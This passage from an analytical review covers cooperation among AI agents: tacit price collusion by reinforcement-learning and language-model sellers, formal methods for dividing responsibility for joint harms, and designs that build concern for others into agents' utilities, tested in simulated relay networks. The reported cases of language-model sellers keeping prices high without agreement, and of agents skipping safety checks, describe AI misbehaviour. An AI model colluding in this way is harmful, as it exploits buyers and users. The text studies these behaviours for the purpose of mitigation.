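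Calvano and colleagues found that the programs punished a price cut with a period of low prices and then gradually returned to high ones. High prices without this punishment might only have meant that the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other. When the researchers made the programs care much less about later rounds, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, as one would expect if the threat of punishment had been keeping prices up. The main reason to doubt the practical danger was that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

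Language models can collude on price without that training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Fish and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first experiment on "autonomous algorithmic collusion" among language-model sellers. The term means prices above the competitive level that arise without any human design to collude. Later experiments have mostly tested how robust the effect is. Keppo and colleagues found that two sellers run by the model DeepSeek-R1, both told to maximise profit over a long horizon, priced 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted sellers priced competitively. The increase was 10% when only one of the two was patient, and 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. With three patient sellers it was 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

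Lee's sellers were four inexpensive models with little or no reasoning enabled, so the results apply more to cheap deployments than to the strongest models. When all four sellers ran the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT. The GPT sellers still harmed buyers, because their prices drifted above the level that maximises profit. Those prices drove away so many customers that the sellers' own profits suffered, so a test for collusion based only on profits would have missed the harm.

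How a seller sets up its agent also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that saw a full history, including their rivals' prices, kept prices high even in a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results moved towards the competitive price. When features of the set-up were changed one at a time, hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Some of the responsibility for a high price may therefore belong to whoever decided what the agent would see.

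Buyers may still be exploited when they have their own agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, learn complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases.

If buyers' interests count, the responsible action for a seller is to price competitively. In a single round this takes no restraint, because undercutting also earns the seller the most. It becomes a responsible choice in the strict sense when sellers meet repeatedly and a seller that cuts its price today would lose its share of high profits later. A designer who trained pricing agents to cooperate with every agent they met would be training them to keep prices high.

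### Dividing responsibility for an outcome

When several agents bring about a bad outcome together, how much each of them answers for it is a separate question from whether each chose responsibly. Lee also ran markets in which the sellers used different models. Gemini opened with the highest price and settled at the highest price. Its rivals priced a few cents lower and collected more of the profit, with DeepSeek taking the largest share. It is not obvious which seller should answer for the outcome, because Gemini did the most to raise the price but DeepSeek profited most from it.

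In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) start instead from what the agents could have done to prevent the outcome. They look for the smallest groups of agents that had the power to prevent it, and define that power in three ways.

- *Forward responsibility* applies before anyone has acted. A group has it if its members, acting together, could guarantee to avoid the outcome whatever everyone else did.
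- *Strategic backward responsibility* applies to a particular course of events. A group has it if, at some point along the way, its members could have guaranteed to avoid the outcome from then on, given what they knew.
- *Causal backward responsibility* does not require that knowledge. A group has it if acting differently would have avoided the outcome while everyone else kept to the same strategy.

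Suppose four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can save one victim. Any three of them could save everyone, so all four have equal forward responsibility. The first and third bystanders help, the second and fourth do not, and one victim dies. Strategic responsibility falls entirely on the fourth, who could see that one more helper would be enough. The second could not be sure that their own help would be enough. But it would also have saved the last victim if the others had still acted as they did, so the second and fourth share causal responsibility.

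Baier and colleagues turn these groups into shares using the *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing a joint result among the members of a team. If the agents join a group one at a time, in random order, an agent's share is the probability that its arrival makes the group able to prevent the outcome. In the accident, each bystander's forward share is a quarter. The fourth bystander has a strategic share of 1, and the second and fourth each have a causal share of a half.

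The method is most useful when no single agent could have changed anything. If a proposal loses a secret ballot by 7 votes to 4, none of the seven who voted against it could have saved it alone, but any two of them could have. Each of the seven therefore has a causal share of one seventh. (Baier and colleagues print one quarter, which must be a slip, since their shares have to add up to 1.)

This result is controversial when two agents each do enough to cause the harm on their own. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone hits it first. Under the leading formal account of causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, only Suzy is a cause. Baier and colleagues hold both equally responsible and compare them to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment; few people would excuse the one whose bullet arrived second. Their view seems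 better for software agents, because a few milliseconds of network delay could decide which of two agents acted first.

Suppose the outcome to be explained is that no seller in Lee's market offered a price below 2 in a given round. Each of the four sellers could have prevented this alone by cutting its price, so each has a causal share of a quarter, whether it led or followed the others. By design, the shares do not depend on who profited.

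Calculating exact shares can take a lot of computation. A computer can quickly check whether a given group could have prevented the outcome, but an agent's share generally depends on every possible group, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Assigning causal responsibility also requires knowing what the other agents would have done had things gone differently, which is not in the record of their actions.

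### Avoiding responsibility in advance

These definitions assign responsibility for a known outcome. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, ask how an agent should act if it wants to avoid responsibility. They call an agent *passively responsible* for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it, given what the others did. Before acting, the agent can consider everything the others might do and find, for each of its options, the worst outcome it could be responsible for. It then chooses the option for which that outcome is least bad.

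Parker and colleagues prove that this is the same as minimising regret, the gap between what an agent achieved and the best it could have achieved against the same choices by the others. They compare sets of satisfied goals, but the idea also works with numbers. Suppose an agent in the running prisoner's dilemma measures regret by its own payoff. It should defect, because defecting never causes regret, while cooperating may leave it with 6 when it could have had 10. If it instead measures regret by both agents' combined payoff, it should cooperate, because cooperating raises the total whatever the other does, while defecting may produce a total of 2 when it could have been 10. Minimising regret therefore does not replace a welfare standard, because the choice that minimises regret depends on the standard the agent starts with.

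An agent may also have an excuse. Suppose a cleaning robot in a shopping centre has time either to empty the bins or to water the plants, and a customer may be blocking one or the other. If the robot goes to the bins and finds them blocked, it is passively responsible for leaving the plants dry, because it could have watered them instead. Its excuse is that going to the bins would have been the better choice if the customer had been standing by the plants. It has no excuse if the alternative would have been at least as good wherever the customer stood. Parker and colleagues show that an agent avoids inexcusable responsibility exactly when no alternative to its choice is at least as good in every case and better in some. They also prove that at least one option always meets this condition and minimises regret.

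The approach suits an agent that has no idea what the others will do. It ignores probabilities, so a robot cannot use its knowledge that customers almost always stand by the bins. It also considers one agent at a time and cannot represent responsibility that belongs to a group.

### Making responsibility part of what an agent wants

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use Shapley shares to guide the agents' choices. Each agent maximises

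expected payoff − λ × its share of responsibility for a named bad outcome

where λ sets how heavily responsibility counts. An agent with this utility does not have to care about the others' payoffs in general. It only has to avoid contributing to that outcome.

In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow and crash if neither stops. A car that brakes may still slide into the junction, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. If neither brakes, Mu and Najib find each car's share of responsibility by calculating the probability of a crash when some of the cars keep to what they did and the others do their best to avoid a crash.

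| Cars that keep to not braking | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| first only | 0.6 |
| second only | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The first car's choice not to brake adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash if the second car brakes (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if it does not (1 − 0.2). Its share of responsibility is the average of the two, 0.64. For the second car the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car because they might have crashed even if both had braked.

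A car that brakes reduces its share to zero. If λ is 10, as in one of Mu and Najib's examples, braking is therefore worth 6.4 to the first car and 2.4 to the second, in addition to the lower risk of a crash. The first car has more reason to brake because its brakes are more likely to work.

That seems fair at the junction, but it reduces a car's share when its equipment is poor. A car with no working brakes would have a share of zero, and the other car's share would rise to 0.8. The calculation covers only the choices inside the game, which begins after somebody has decided to send the car out in the snow. To hold anyone responsible for that decision, a modeller has to include it as an earlier move.

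### How the blame rule changes the equilibrium

The choice between these definitions can determine whether the agents behave safely. Suppose three agents run parts of a shared system, and each gains 2 by skipping a safety check. If only one skips it, nothing happens. If two or more do, the system fails and harms its users. The agents responsible under the chosen definition split a total penalty B equally. B could be a fine or a term in the agents' own utility, since the arithmetic is the same.

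Under one possible rule, the only agents to blame are those that could have prevented the harm on their own. Under another, every agent that skipped the check is to blame. An agent that does the check always gets a payoff of 0. The payoffs for skipping it are as follows.

| Other agents that skip the check | Payoff for skipping if blame requires power to prevent the harm alone | Payoff for skipping if all who skip share the blame |
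|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 − B/2 | 2 − B/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − B/3 |

The rules differ only when all three agents skip the check. Under the first rule, no agent is then penalised, because the system would have failed whatever that agent did. Each agent gets 2 and would get 0 by doing the check, so "all unsafe" is an equilibrium however large the penalty is. If two agents are already skipping the check, the third therefore gains 2 by joining them, which also frees the other two from blame.

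Under the second rule, each of the three pays B/3. Skipping the check is still worthwhile if B is below 6. Above 6, each agent does better by performing it, so "all unsafe" is no longer stable. The Shapley value supports this rule. When all three skip the check, any two of them could have prevented the harm, as with the voters, so each has a share of one third. When only two skip it, either could have prevented the harm alone, so each has a share of one half.

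An agent that followed Parker and colleagues' advice and aimed only to prevent the harm would do the check under either rule, because only skipping it could turn out to be what let the harm happen. The problem with the first rule arises when agents weigh the penalty against the gain and expect the others to skip the check.

A penalty B just above 6 still does not make the system safe. The agents will never all do the check, because an agent that skips it alone gains 2 and harms nobody. If no agent randomises, exactly one skips the check in every stable outcome. Identical agents that cannot settle which one skips will each do so at random, and the system fails when two or three skip together. With B just above 6, each agent skips the check about half the time and the system fails in about 50% of cases. The failure rate drops to about 10% if B is 12 and about 2% if B is 24.

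The penalty also has to grow with the size of the group. If N agents each gain 2 and share the blame equally, "all unsafe" remains stable until B exceeds 2N. For a hundred agents the threshold is 200, even if the harm to users is no greater than it was with three.

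## Building concern for others into an agent's goals

A penalty for blame gives an agent a reason to avoid one specified outcome. A designer can also make the agent value other agents' payoffs in general, so it helps them even when nobody would blame it for refusing. Designers can define this concern in several ways, which can produce quite different behaviour on the same payoffs.

### Computational transcendence

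Deshmukh and Srinivasa call their design *computational transcendence*. An agent still maximises its own utility, as in ordinary game theory, but that utility includes the payoffs of whatever the agent identifies with, much as parents count a child's success as their own.

- The *identity set* contains everything the agent identifies with, including itself. A member can be another agent, a group or a cause such as human rights, provided the designer can work out what it gains or loses from each choice.
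- The *semantic distance* d measures how remote the agent considers each member. Its distance to itself is 0.
- The *elasticity* γ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily the agent identifies with anything besides itself.

The agent multiplies each member's payoff by γ^d, which is its concern weight g for that member. With an elasticity of 0.5, a neighbour at distance 1 has a weight of 0.5 and a neighbour at distance 2 has a weight of 0.25, while the agent's own payoff has a weight of 1. The agent's *weighted utility* is the weighted average of all these payoffs. If A identifies only with itself and B, its weighted utility is

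(A's payoff + g × B's payoff) / (1 + g)

Dividing by 1 + g keeps the result on the same scale as the payoffs and has no effect on what the agent chooses.

Concern for a cause is harder to build into an agent's goals than concern for other agents. *An Identity Based Agent Model for Value Alignment* (2024) points out that an agent's identity set stays the same from one situation to the next, while the quantities the agent can measure change. If an agent identifies with privacy, someone has to specify how each action affects privacy in every new setting.

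### How much concern the prisoner's dilemma requires

In the running example, A's weighted utility is as follows (before the division by 1 + g).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6 + 6g | 10g |
| **A defects** | 10 | 1 + g |

Cooperating with a defector lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 9, so A cooperates if g is above 1/9. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers A's payoff by 4 and raises B's by only 6, so A cooperates only if g is above 2/3. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, give the general thresholds as (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector and (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator.

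Deshmukh and Srinivasa derive a different threshold by assuming that B is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then gives A an average of 3 + 8g and defecting gives it an average of 5.5 + 0.5g, so A cooperates if g is above 1/3.

Mutual cooperation is still unstable. If two agents with a concern weight of 0.5 each treat the other's choice as a coin toss, both will cooperate. But once an agent knows or learns from experience that the other will cooperate, its best reply is to defect, which scores 10, against 9 for cooperating.

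| Concern weight | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/9 | defect | defect | prisoner's dilemma |
| 1/9 to 2/3 | defect | cooperate | chicken |
| above 2/3 | cooperate | cooperate | harmony |

In the middle range, concern for the other agent turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, which has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent cooperates and the other exploits it. In the third, each agent cooperates with probability (9g − 1)/(3 + 3g), which is 78% when g is 0.5. Both agents then cooperate about 60% of the time, and each gets an average material payoff of 5.4, compared with 1 for selfish agents. Moderate concern can therefore help a lot, but it doesn't make both agents cooperate reliably.

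Other payoffs give a different middle range. In an example from Alger and Weibull, R is 8 and P is 4, with T and S still 10 and 0. The threshold is 1/4 against a cooperator and 2/3 against a defector, so agents whose concern for others lies between the two are in a stag hunt, where reassurance that the other will cooperate helps. In the Forwarder's Dilemma, relaying always lowers a device's own payoff by 0.1 and raises the other's by 1, so both thresholds are 0.1 and there is no middle range.

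The network that Deshmukh and Srinivasa simulate is easier still. A dropped message lowers the sender's payoff by as much as a delivered one raises it, so forwarding a message instead of dropping it improves the sender's payoff by twice the message's value. If a message is worth 10 and forwarding it lowers the forwarder's payoff by 1, a concern weight of 0.05 is enough. Success in that network is therefore weak evidence of success in the prisoner's dilemma.

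### Identifying with a group

Deshmukh and Srinivasa also apply the design to their three-player game, in which two players can collude by choosing T at the expense of a third who chooses H. A player can identify with the "world" (all three players) or with its "group" (the players who made the same choice), and it counts the combined payoff of those players. If all combinations of the others' choices are equally likely and the distance is 1, H becomes the better choice on average once γ exceeds 1/9 for a player that identifies with the world, or 1/3 for one that identifies with its group.

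The average again obscures the case that matters, in which exactly one of the other players chooses T. Choosing T as well then raises both the player's own payoff and the world's. Concern for the world therefore gives the player a second reason to collude, and collusion remains an equilibrium at every level of elasticity.

### Minding inequality

A designer who cares about how payoffs are distributed can build that in directly. The best-known design is the *inequity aversion* of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compare with pure benevolence in learning agents. For two players, the utility is

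own payoff − α × (amount by which the agent is behind) − β × (amount by which it is ahead)

Economists often call α envy and β guilt. In the running example, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0, so the exploiter's utility is 10 − 10β. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 6 with no inequality, so neither gains by defecting if β is at least 0.4.

Mutual defection also involves no inequality, though, and it remains an equilibrium whatever the parameters. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets a payoff of 0, which is 10 less than the defector gets, so its utility is −10α, compared with 1 for defecting. Inequity aversion therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With β = 0.5 and no envy (α = 0), the utilities are 5, 6, 1 and 0, the same as for the two warehouse robots, and an agent should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than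 not to cooperate. Envy makes cooperating riskier. If α is also 0.5, the agent has to be about 86% sure that the other will cooperate.

The two designs also behave differently when agents divide something. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a fixed sum, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, found that computational transcendence gives the proposer no reason to share. Each unit it hands over takes 1 from its utility and adds back only g, so it keeps everything unless g is exactly 1. A caring recipient accepts this, because its utility is never below zero and rises with the proposer's gain. In the experiments that Chhabra and colleagues cite, by contrast, people most often offer about half, and they reject about half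 of all offers of 20% or less.

An inequity-averse proposer splits the sum equally if β is above 0.5. If β is lower, it offers the least that the recipient will accept, which is α/(1 + 2α) of the sum, or a quarter when the recipient's α is 0.5. A β of 0.4, which is enough to sustain cooperation in the running example, is therefore too low to produce an equal split.

Chhabra and colleagues instead keep computational transcendence and add a fairness threshold. An agent treats any share below the threshold as a loss, whether the share is its own or the other player's, and weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. With a threshold of one half and an elasticity of 0.5, a recipient rejects anything less than half, and a proposer offers more the closer it considers the recipient to be. The threshold is needed because concern for others makes an agent willing to give up a little so that someone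 else gains a lot, and dividing a fixed sum offers no such opportunity.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

*Universalising* agents take no account of anyone else's payoff. They ask what they themselves would get if others acted as they do. Alger and Weibull call an agent that gives this question some weight *homo moralis*. If κ is the weight, between 0 and 1, its utility from an action is

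(1 − κ) × (its actual payoff) + κ × (its payoff if the other player did the same)

When such an agent cooperates with a defector, it gets 0 but would have got 6 if the other had also cooperated, so its utility is 6κ. When it defects against a cooperator, it gets 10 but would have got 1 if the other had also defected, so its utility is 10(1 − κ) + κ, or 10 − 9κ. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection still give 6 and 1. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to a defector if κ is above 1/6, and to a cooperator if κ is above 4/9. Between those values the game is chicken, as it was for moderately caring agents.

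If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a universalising agent cooperates when κ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for g. These thresholds are equal in every prisoner's dilemma, so a modeller who compares only them cannot tell the two designs apart.

The threshold of 4/9 assumes that an agent either cooperates or defects outright. An agent that can randomise could instead defect one time in ten. If both agents did so, each would average 5.77, which is 0.23 less than under mutual cooperation, whereas defecting that often against a steady cooperator gains 0.4. At κ = 0.5 the gain outweighs the loss. The gain is even larger relative to the loss when defections are rarer, so κ has to reach 2/3, the same level that weighted utility requires, before the agent will always cooperate with a cooperator.

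Universalising works best when agents need to choose the same action. Suppose two devices can communicate only if they use the same radio channel. Each gets 6 if both use a clear channel, 1 if both use a noisy one, and 0 if they choose different channels. If both are on the noisy channel, concern for the other gives neither a reason to switch, because switching alone leaves both with 0. A universalising device switches if 6κ is more than 1. Alger and Weibull conclude that in coordination games this kind of morality can eliminate bad equilibria that altruism cannot.

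Universalising does worse when agents should act differently from one another. In the volunteer's dilemma, a fully universalising monitor (κ = 1) that cannot randomise always repairs the fault, so five such monitors all repair the same one. If they can randomise, they each volunteer with the probability that works best when all of them use it. For five monitors and a repair whose cost is a fifth of its benefit, this probability is 55%, and the chance that nobody acts is 2%, compared with 13% among selfish agents. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, proves that finding the best common rule is computationally intractable in general, even for symmetric two-player games. He also shows that universalising agents can fail badly when two actions are equally good, because each agent may choose a different one.

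Istrate cites critics who call universalising magical thinking, because the agent acts as if its choice could determine what others do. The criticism is fair when the other player is a stranger, but it is much weaker for two copies of one program that receive the same inputs and do not randomise, because they will make the same choice.

Designers have started to train agents on these utilities. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated the best strategies for selfish and universalising players in the prisoner's dilemma and related games. They used the resulting reasoning and choices to further train a selfish and a universalising version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. In a simulated market with two sellers, the universalising version set lower prices than the selfish one. It priced below the competitive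 level when the instructions emphasised competition, and when they encouraged collusion, it raised prices less than the selfish version or the original model did.

This is good for buyers but contradicts the formula's prediction. A seller that considers what profit it would make if both sellers charged the same price should favour the collusive price. The model seems to have learned a broader idea of moral behaviour in training, which happened to help here. A designer relying on the calculated thresholds would still need to check what the agent had learned.

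### Concern in larger groups

In the public-goods game, contributing one unit costs an agent 1 − m/N and gives each of the other N − 1 agents m/N. A caring agent therefore contributes if

g × (N − 1) × m/N > 1 − m/N

which simplifies to

g > (N − m) / (m × (N − 1))

With four agents and a multiplier of 1.6, the threshold is 0.5 regardless of what the others contribute. Contributing is dominant above 0.5 and withholding is dominant below it, so there is no middle range where the game resembles chicken.

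The effect of adding agents depends on the kind of good they share. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, each agent's share of the pot shrinks as the group grows, and the threshold rises to 0.58 for ten agents and 0.62 for a hundred. If every agent still gets 0.4 from each unit regardless of group size, as might happen with a data store they can all read, the threshold falls to 0.17 for ten agents and below 0.02 for a hundred. Slight concern is then enough, because each contribution benefits so many others.

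In this game, a universalising agent has the same threshold as a caring one. An inequity-averse agent differs from both because it will never be the only contributor, though it may contribute if the others do. When the other three players contribute, it gets 22 by free-riding, while they get 12 each, and 16 by contributing. Fehr and Schmidt's model averages the inequality over the other players, so the agent prefers to contribute if β, the weight it puts on being ahead of others, is above 0.6.

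| Design | Cooperates with a defector | Cooperates with a cooperator | Contributes when the other three do | Contributes when nobody else does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted utility | g > 1/9 | g > 2/3 | g > 1/2 | g > 1/2 |
| Inequity aversion | never | β > 2/5 | β > 3/5 | never |
| Universalising | κ > 1/6 | κ > 4/9 | κ > 1/2 | κ > 1/2 |

The numbers in different rows measure different things, so a lower threshold does not mean a design is less demanding. The columns where the others behave badly show the more important difference. Inequity-averse agents stop cooperating in those cases, which protects them but can leave the whole group stuck in mutual defection.

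The designs also need different information. A universalising agent in a symmetric game needs to know only its own payoffs, while the other two kinds need to know everyone else's. Mohamed and colleagues deal with this by having each agent learn what earns it rewards and then apply that knowledge to what it sees others do. This works best when all the agents want the same things. Otherwise, the agent values what it would have gained in the other's place, which may be of no use to the other.

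### Rating a game by the concern it needs

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proposes a measure that designers can use to compare games before choosing a remedy. It adds a fraction of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and defines the *selfishness level* as the smallest fraction that makes an outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. The higher the level, the more weight agents must give to the group's payoff for such an outcome to be an equilibrium.

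In the running example, an agent that leaves mutual cooperation gains 4 and reduces the total payoff by 2, from 12 to 10. To offset the gain, the agent has to receive twice the total on top of its own payoff, so the selfishness level is 4/2 = 2. Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, that payoff then counts three times and the other agent's counts twice, which gives a concern weight of 2/3, as before. In general, a selfishness level of L corresponds to a concern weight of g = L/(1 + L). The four-agent public-goods game has a selfishness level of 1, so its concern weight is 0.5.

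Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, does not change the selfishness level. Unlike the product of payoffs, it therefore does not depend on the choice of zero point. But the measure requires only that the best outcome be an equilibrium, not that it be the only one. In Alger and Weibull's example with R = 8 and P = 4, the selfishness level is 1/3, equivalent to a concern weight of 1/4. Two agents with a weight of 0.3 would have no reason to leave either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

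Apt and Schäfer also find games with an infinite selfishness level, including the tragedy of the commons, in which agents choose how much of a shared resource to use, and Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. When the combined payoff is at its maximum, an agent that takes or produces slightly more gains something while the total hardly changes, so an agent with any concern weight below 1 still benefits from doing so. The shortfall may be tiny. With two firms, no production costs and a price that falls steadily as output rises, firms with a weight of 0.95 would produce only about 1% more than the amount that maximises their combined profit.

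### The case for concern and the risk of exploitation

Concern for others is attractive mainly because it can work in a single meeting between strangers, with nobody watching and no future rounds in which to punish a defector. It also responds to the payoffs, unlike a fixed rule such as "always relay". If the burden of relaying a message outweighed the message's benefit, a caring device would drop it, as collective welfare requires. Deshmukh and Srinivasa add that an agent's interests can include those of others from the start, so morality need not be a separate module that competes with the agent's interests.

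A selfish agent can exploit one that cares about others. Suppose A weights B's payoff equally with its own and B cares only about itself. A cooperates and B defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 10. A's weighted utility is still (0 + 10)/2 = 5, as Deshmukh and Srinivasa acknowledge, and defecting would reduce it to 1, so A has no reason to stop cooperating. The utility of a fully universalising agent would be even more misleading here, because it would be 6, the same as under mutual cooperation. Anyone who monitored only these utilities could miss that the agent's own payoff was 0, so designers should record material payoffs separately.

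It is less obvious that A is making a mistake. Its cooperation raises the combined payoff from 2 to 10, so A should continue if the aim is to maximise the total. Deshmukh and Srinivasa prefer the product of payoffs, which is 0 when B exploits A and 1 when both defect, so by their measure A should defect. Even if the higher total is worth having, B's owner has no reason to build a more considerate agent, since B gets 10 from exploiting A and would get only 6 from cooperating. Determining whether caring agents can survive among agents like B requires a model of the whole population.

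Letting the agent choose its values does not solve the problem. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) argue in *Angels and devils on our shoulders* that real moral agency requires a choice between principles, which an agent with a built-in concern weight never makes. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses both an action and a standard for judging the result, either its own payoff or the other player's. In one kind of equilibrium, a selfish player defects and an empathetic player cooperates. With the payoffs from the running example, both have a utility of 10, the highest in the game, although the empathetic player receives nothing.

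In another equilibrium, both players randomise, and each chooses empathy and cooperates with probability 9/13, or 69%. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann compared such predictions with three sets of experiments on people and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between predicted and observed cooperation across games. Each set contained only four to seven comparable games, and a high correlation shows that cooperation rose and fell as predicted, not that the predicted levels were accurate. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann recognise that the prediction also depends on how the modeller scales the two standards against each other.

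In computational transcendence, an agent can defend itself against a neighbour that exploits it by increasing its semantic distance from that neighbour. In the running example, A stops cooperating with a known defector once g, the elasticity raised to the power of the distance, falls below 1/9. This happens at a distance of about 3.2 with an elasticity of 0.5, and about 21 with an elasticity of 0.9. With an elasticity of 1 it never happens, because g stays at 1 whatever the distance.

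This complicates Deshmukh and Srinivasa's suggestion that designers could require every agent in a system to have a minimum elasticity. A minimum of 0.8 would make mutual cooperation stable between agents at distance 1, where g is 0.8, but not at distance 2, where it is 0.64. Raising the minimum would extend cooperation to more distant agents, but would also make every agent slower to withdraw from one that exploited it.

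## Testing caring agents in simulation

The thresholds in the previous section apply to one or two agents whose concern for others never changes. A simulation can include many agents, let them adjust to how others treat them, and add selfish agents that exploit the others. It also needs extra assumptions, such as how an agent turns utilities into choices, and these assumptions can produce cooperation that has little to do with caring.

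### A network of relaying agents

Deshmukh and Srinivasa tested computational transcendence on a random network of 100 agents. The agents send messages in batches of 200, called epochs, and an intermediary relays or drops each one. If the intermediary relays the message, the sender gains 10 and the intermediary loses 1. If the intermediary drops it, the sender loses 10.

Leaving out the division by 1 + g, an intermediary with concern weight g for the sender gets 10g − 1 from relaying and −10g from dropping, which gives the threshold of 0.05 mentioned earlier. In general, relaying is at least as good as dropping if

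g ≥ cost of relaying / (2 × value of the message)

The 2 is there because a dropped message counts as a loss. If the sender got 0 instead, dropping would also give the intermediary 0, and the threshold would be 0.1.

The agents choose actions using a *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so they sometimes take the worse option. With a relaying cost of 1, the rule gives these probabilities.

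| Concern weight for the sender | Chance of relaying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |

An agent with no concern for anyone still relays more than a quarter of messages under this rule. That share also depends on the units used for payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 10 would reduce the share to less than 0.01%, even though the game would be unchanged.

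Deshmukh and Srinivasa found that the relay rate rose quickly with elasticity and reached 100%. This could be predicted from the formula without a simulation, because every agent starts at distance 1 from its neighbours, where g equals the elasticity. The result therefore mainly confirms that the program works as its designers intended.

### Learning whom to care about

After each epoch, an agent works out what share of its utility and what share of its costs came from each neighbour. To defend itself against exploitation, it moves closer to a neighbour whose share of the utility is larger than its share of the costs, and away from one whose share of the costs is larger.

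The defence has a weakness, because some of that utility is vicarious. When an agent relays a neighbour's message, it credits that neighbour with 10g of utility. With g at 0.8, this is 8 per message, while the agent deducts 10 for each of its own messages that the neighbour drops. A neighbour therefore keeps a positive balance even if it drops two of the agent's messages for every three of its own that the agent relays.

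The adjustments are also tiny: no distance can change by more than 0.01 in an epoch, because the learning rate is 0.01 and the two shares can differ by at most 1. Learning is supposed to stop once changes fall below 0.01. That threshold must apply to something larger than a single distance, perhaps the total change over all links, or learning would stop almost immediately.

An agent with an elasticity of 0.8 prefers to relay a neighbour's messages until the distance between them exceeds 13.4. If the distance started at 1 and grew by the largest possible step each epoch, it would take more than 1,200 epochs to get that far. At that point, the agent would still relay half of the neighbour's messages under the softmax rule.

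In a second version, agents adjust their elasticity too. Each agent subtracts the utility it gave its neighbours from the utility it received, and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the result by a learning rate and adds the product to its elasticity. Since the sigmoid is never negative, the rule as printed can raise elasticity but never lower it. An agent that gave exactly as much as it received raises its elasticity by half the learning rate, and one that gave far more than it received barely raises it.

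Agents that started with low elasticity ended at about 0.6 on average, and those that started higher ended higher. Nearly all messages got through in both groups, and Deshmukh and Srinivasa conclude that a designer does not need to find the right elasticity in advance. Unless their program differs from the printed formula, this is weak evidence, because elasticity could only rise and the agents could not learn that they cared too much. Subtracting one half from the sigmoid would let elasticity fall as well as rise, so the experiment could properly test their conclusion.

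### Selfish agents in the network

Deshmukh and Srinivasa then made 20% of the agents selfish and placed them at the best-connected points of the network. The other agents kept relaying and became more distant from the selfish agents than from one another, but the selfish agents earned more material payoff than the caring ones. The caring agents' total utility was higher only because it included their vicarious gains. Deshmukh and Srinivasa acknowledge that nothing deters the selfish agents from exploiting the caring ones.

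The placement may be a milder test than it sounds. According to the paper, the program picks senders, intermediaries and receivers uniformly at random. If so, a well-connected agent handles no more traffic than any other.

When the proportion of selfish agents increased, both kinds of agent did worse, and Deshmukh and Srinivasa regard this as a disincentive for selfish agents to become more common. But it would not deter any individual agent, as an example shows. Suppose each agent sends two messages and is asked to relay two per epoch, sending also costs 1, caring agents always relay, and selfish agents never do. If q is the proportion of selfish agents, their average material payoff is 18 − 40q, which is always 2 more than the caring agents' 16 − 40q. With 20% selfish agents, the payoffs are 10 and 8, and with 40% they fall to 2 and 0.

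Deshmukh and Srinivasa also varied the proportion of selfish agents and the elasticity of the others together, sending 5,000 test messages through each trained network. Across all the combinations, they report that 58.68% more messages were relayed than dropped when agents adjusted only their distances, and 67.77% more when they also adjusted elasticity. These figures are the relay rate minus the drop rate, or 2r − 1 for a relay rate of r, so the relay rates were about 79% and 84%. Adjusting elasticity therefore added 4.5 percentage points to the relay rate, about half the "10% increase" stated in the paper.

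### A baseline that cannot retaliate

For comparison, Deshmukh and Srinivasa simulated agents that use a strategy they call reciprocity. Each agent starts with a random probability of relaying messages, estimates how often its neighbours relay, and adopts a similar rate. The network settled at relaying about 50% of messages, well below the rate for caring agents except when elasticity was low.

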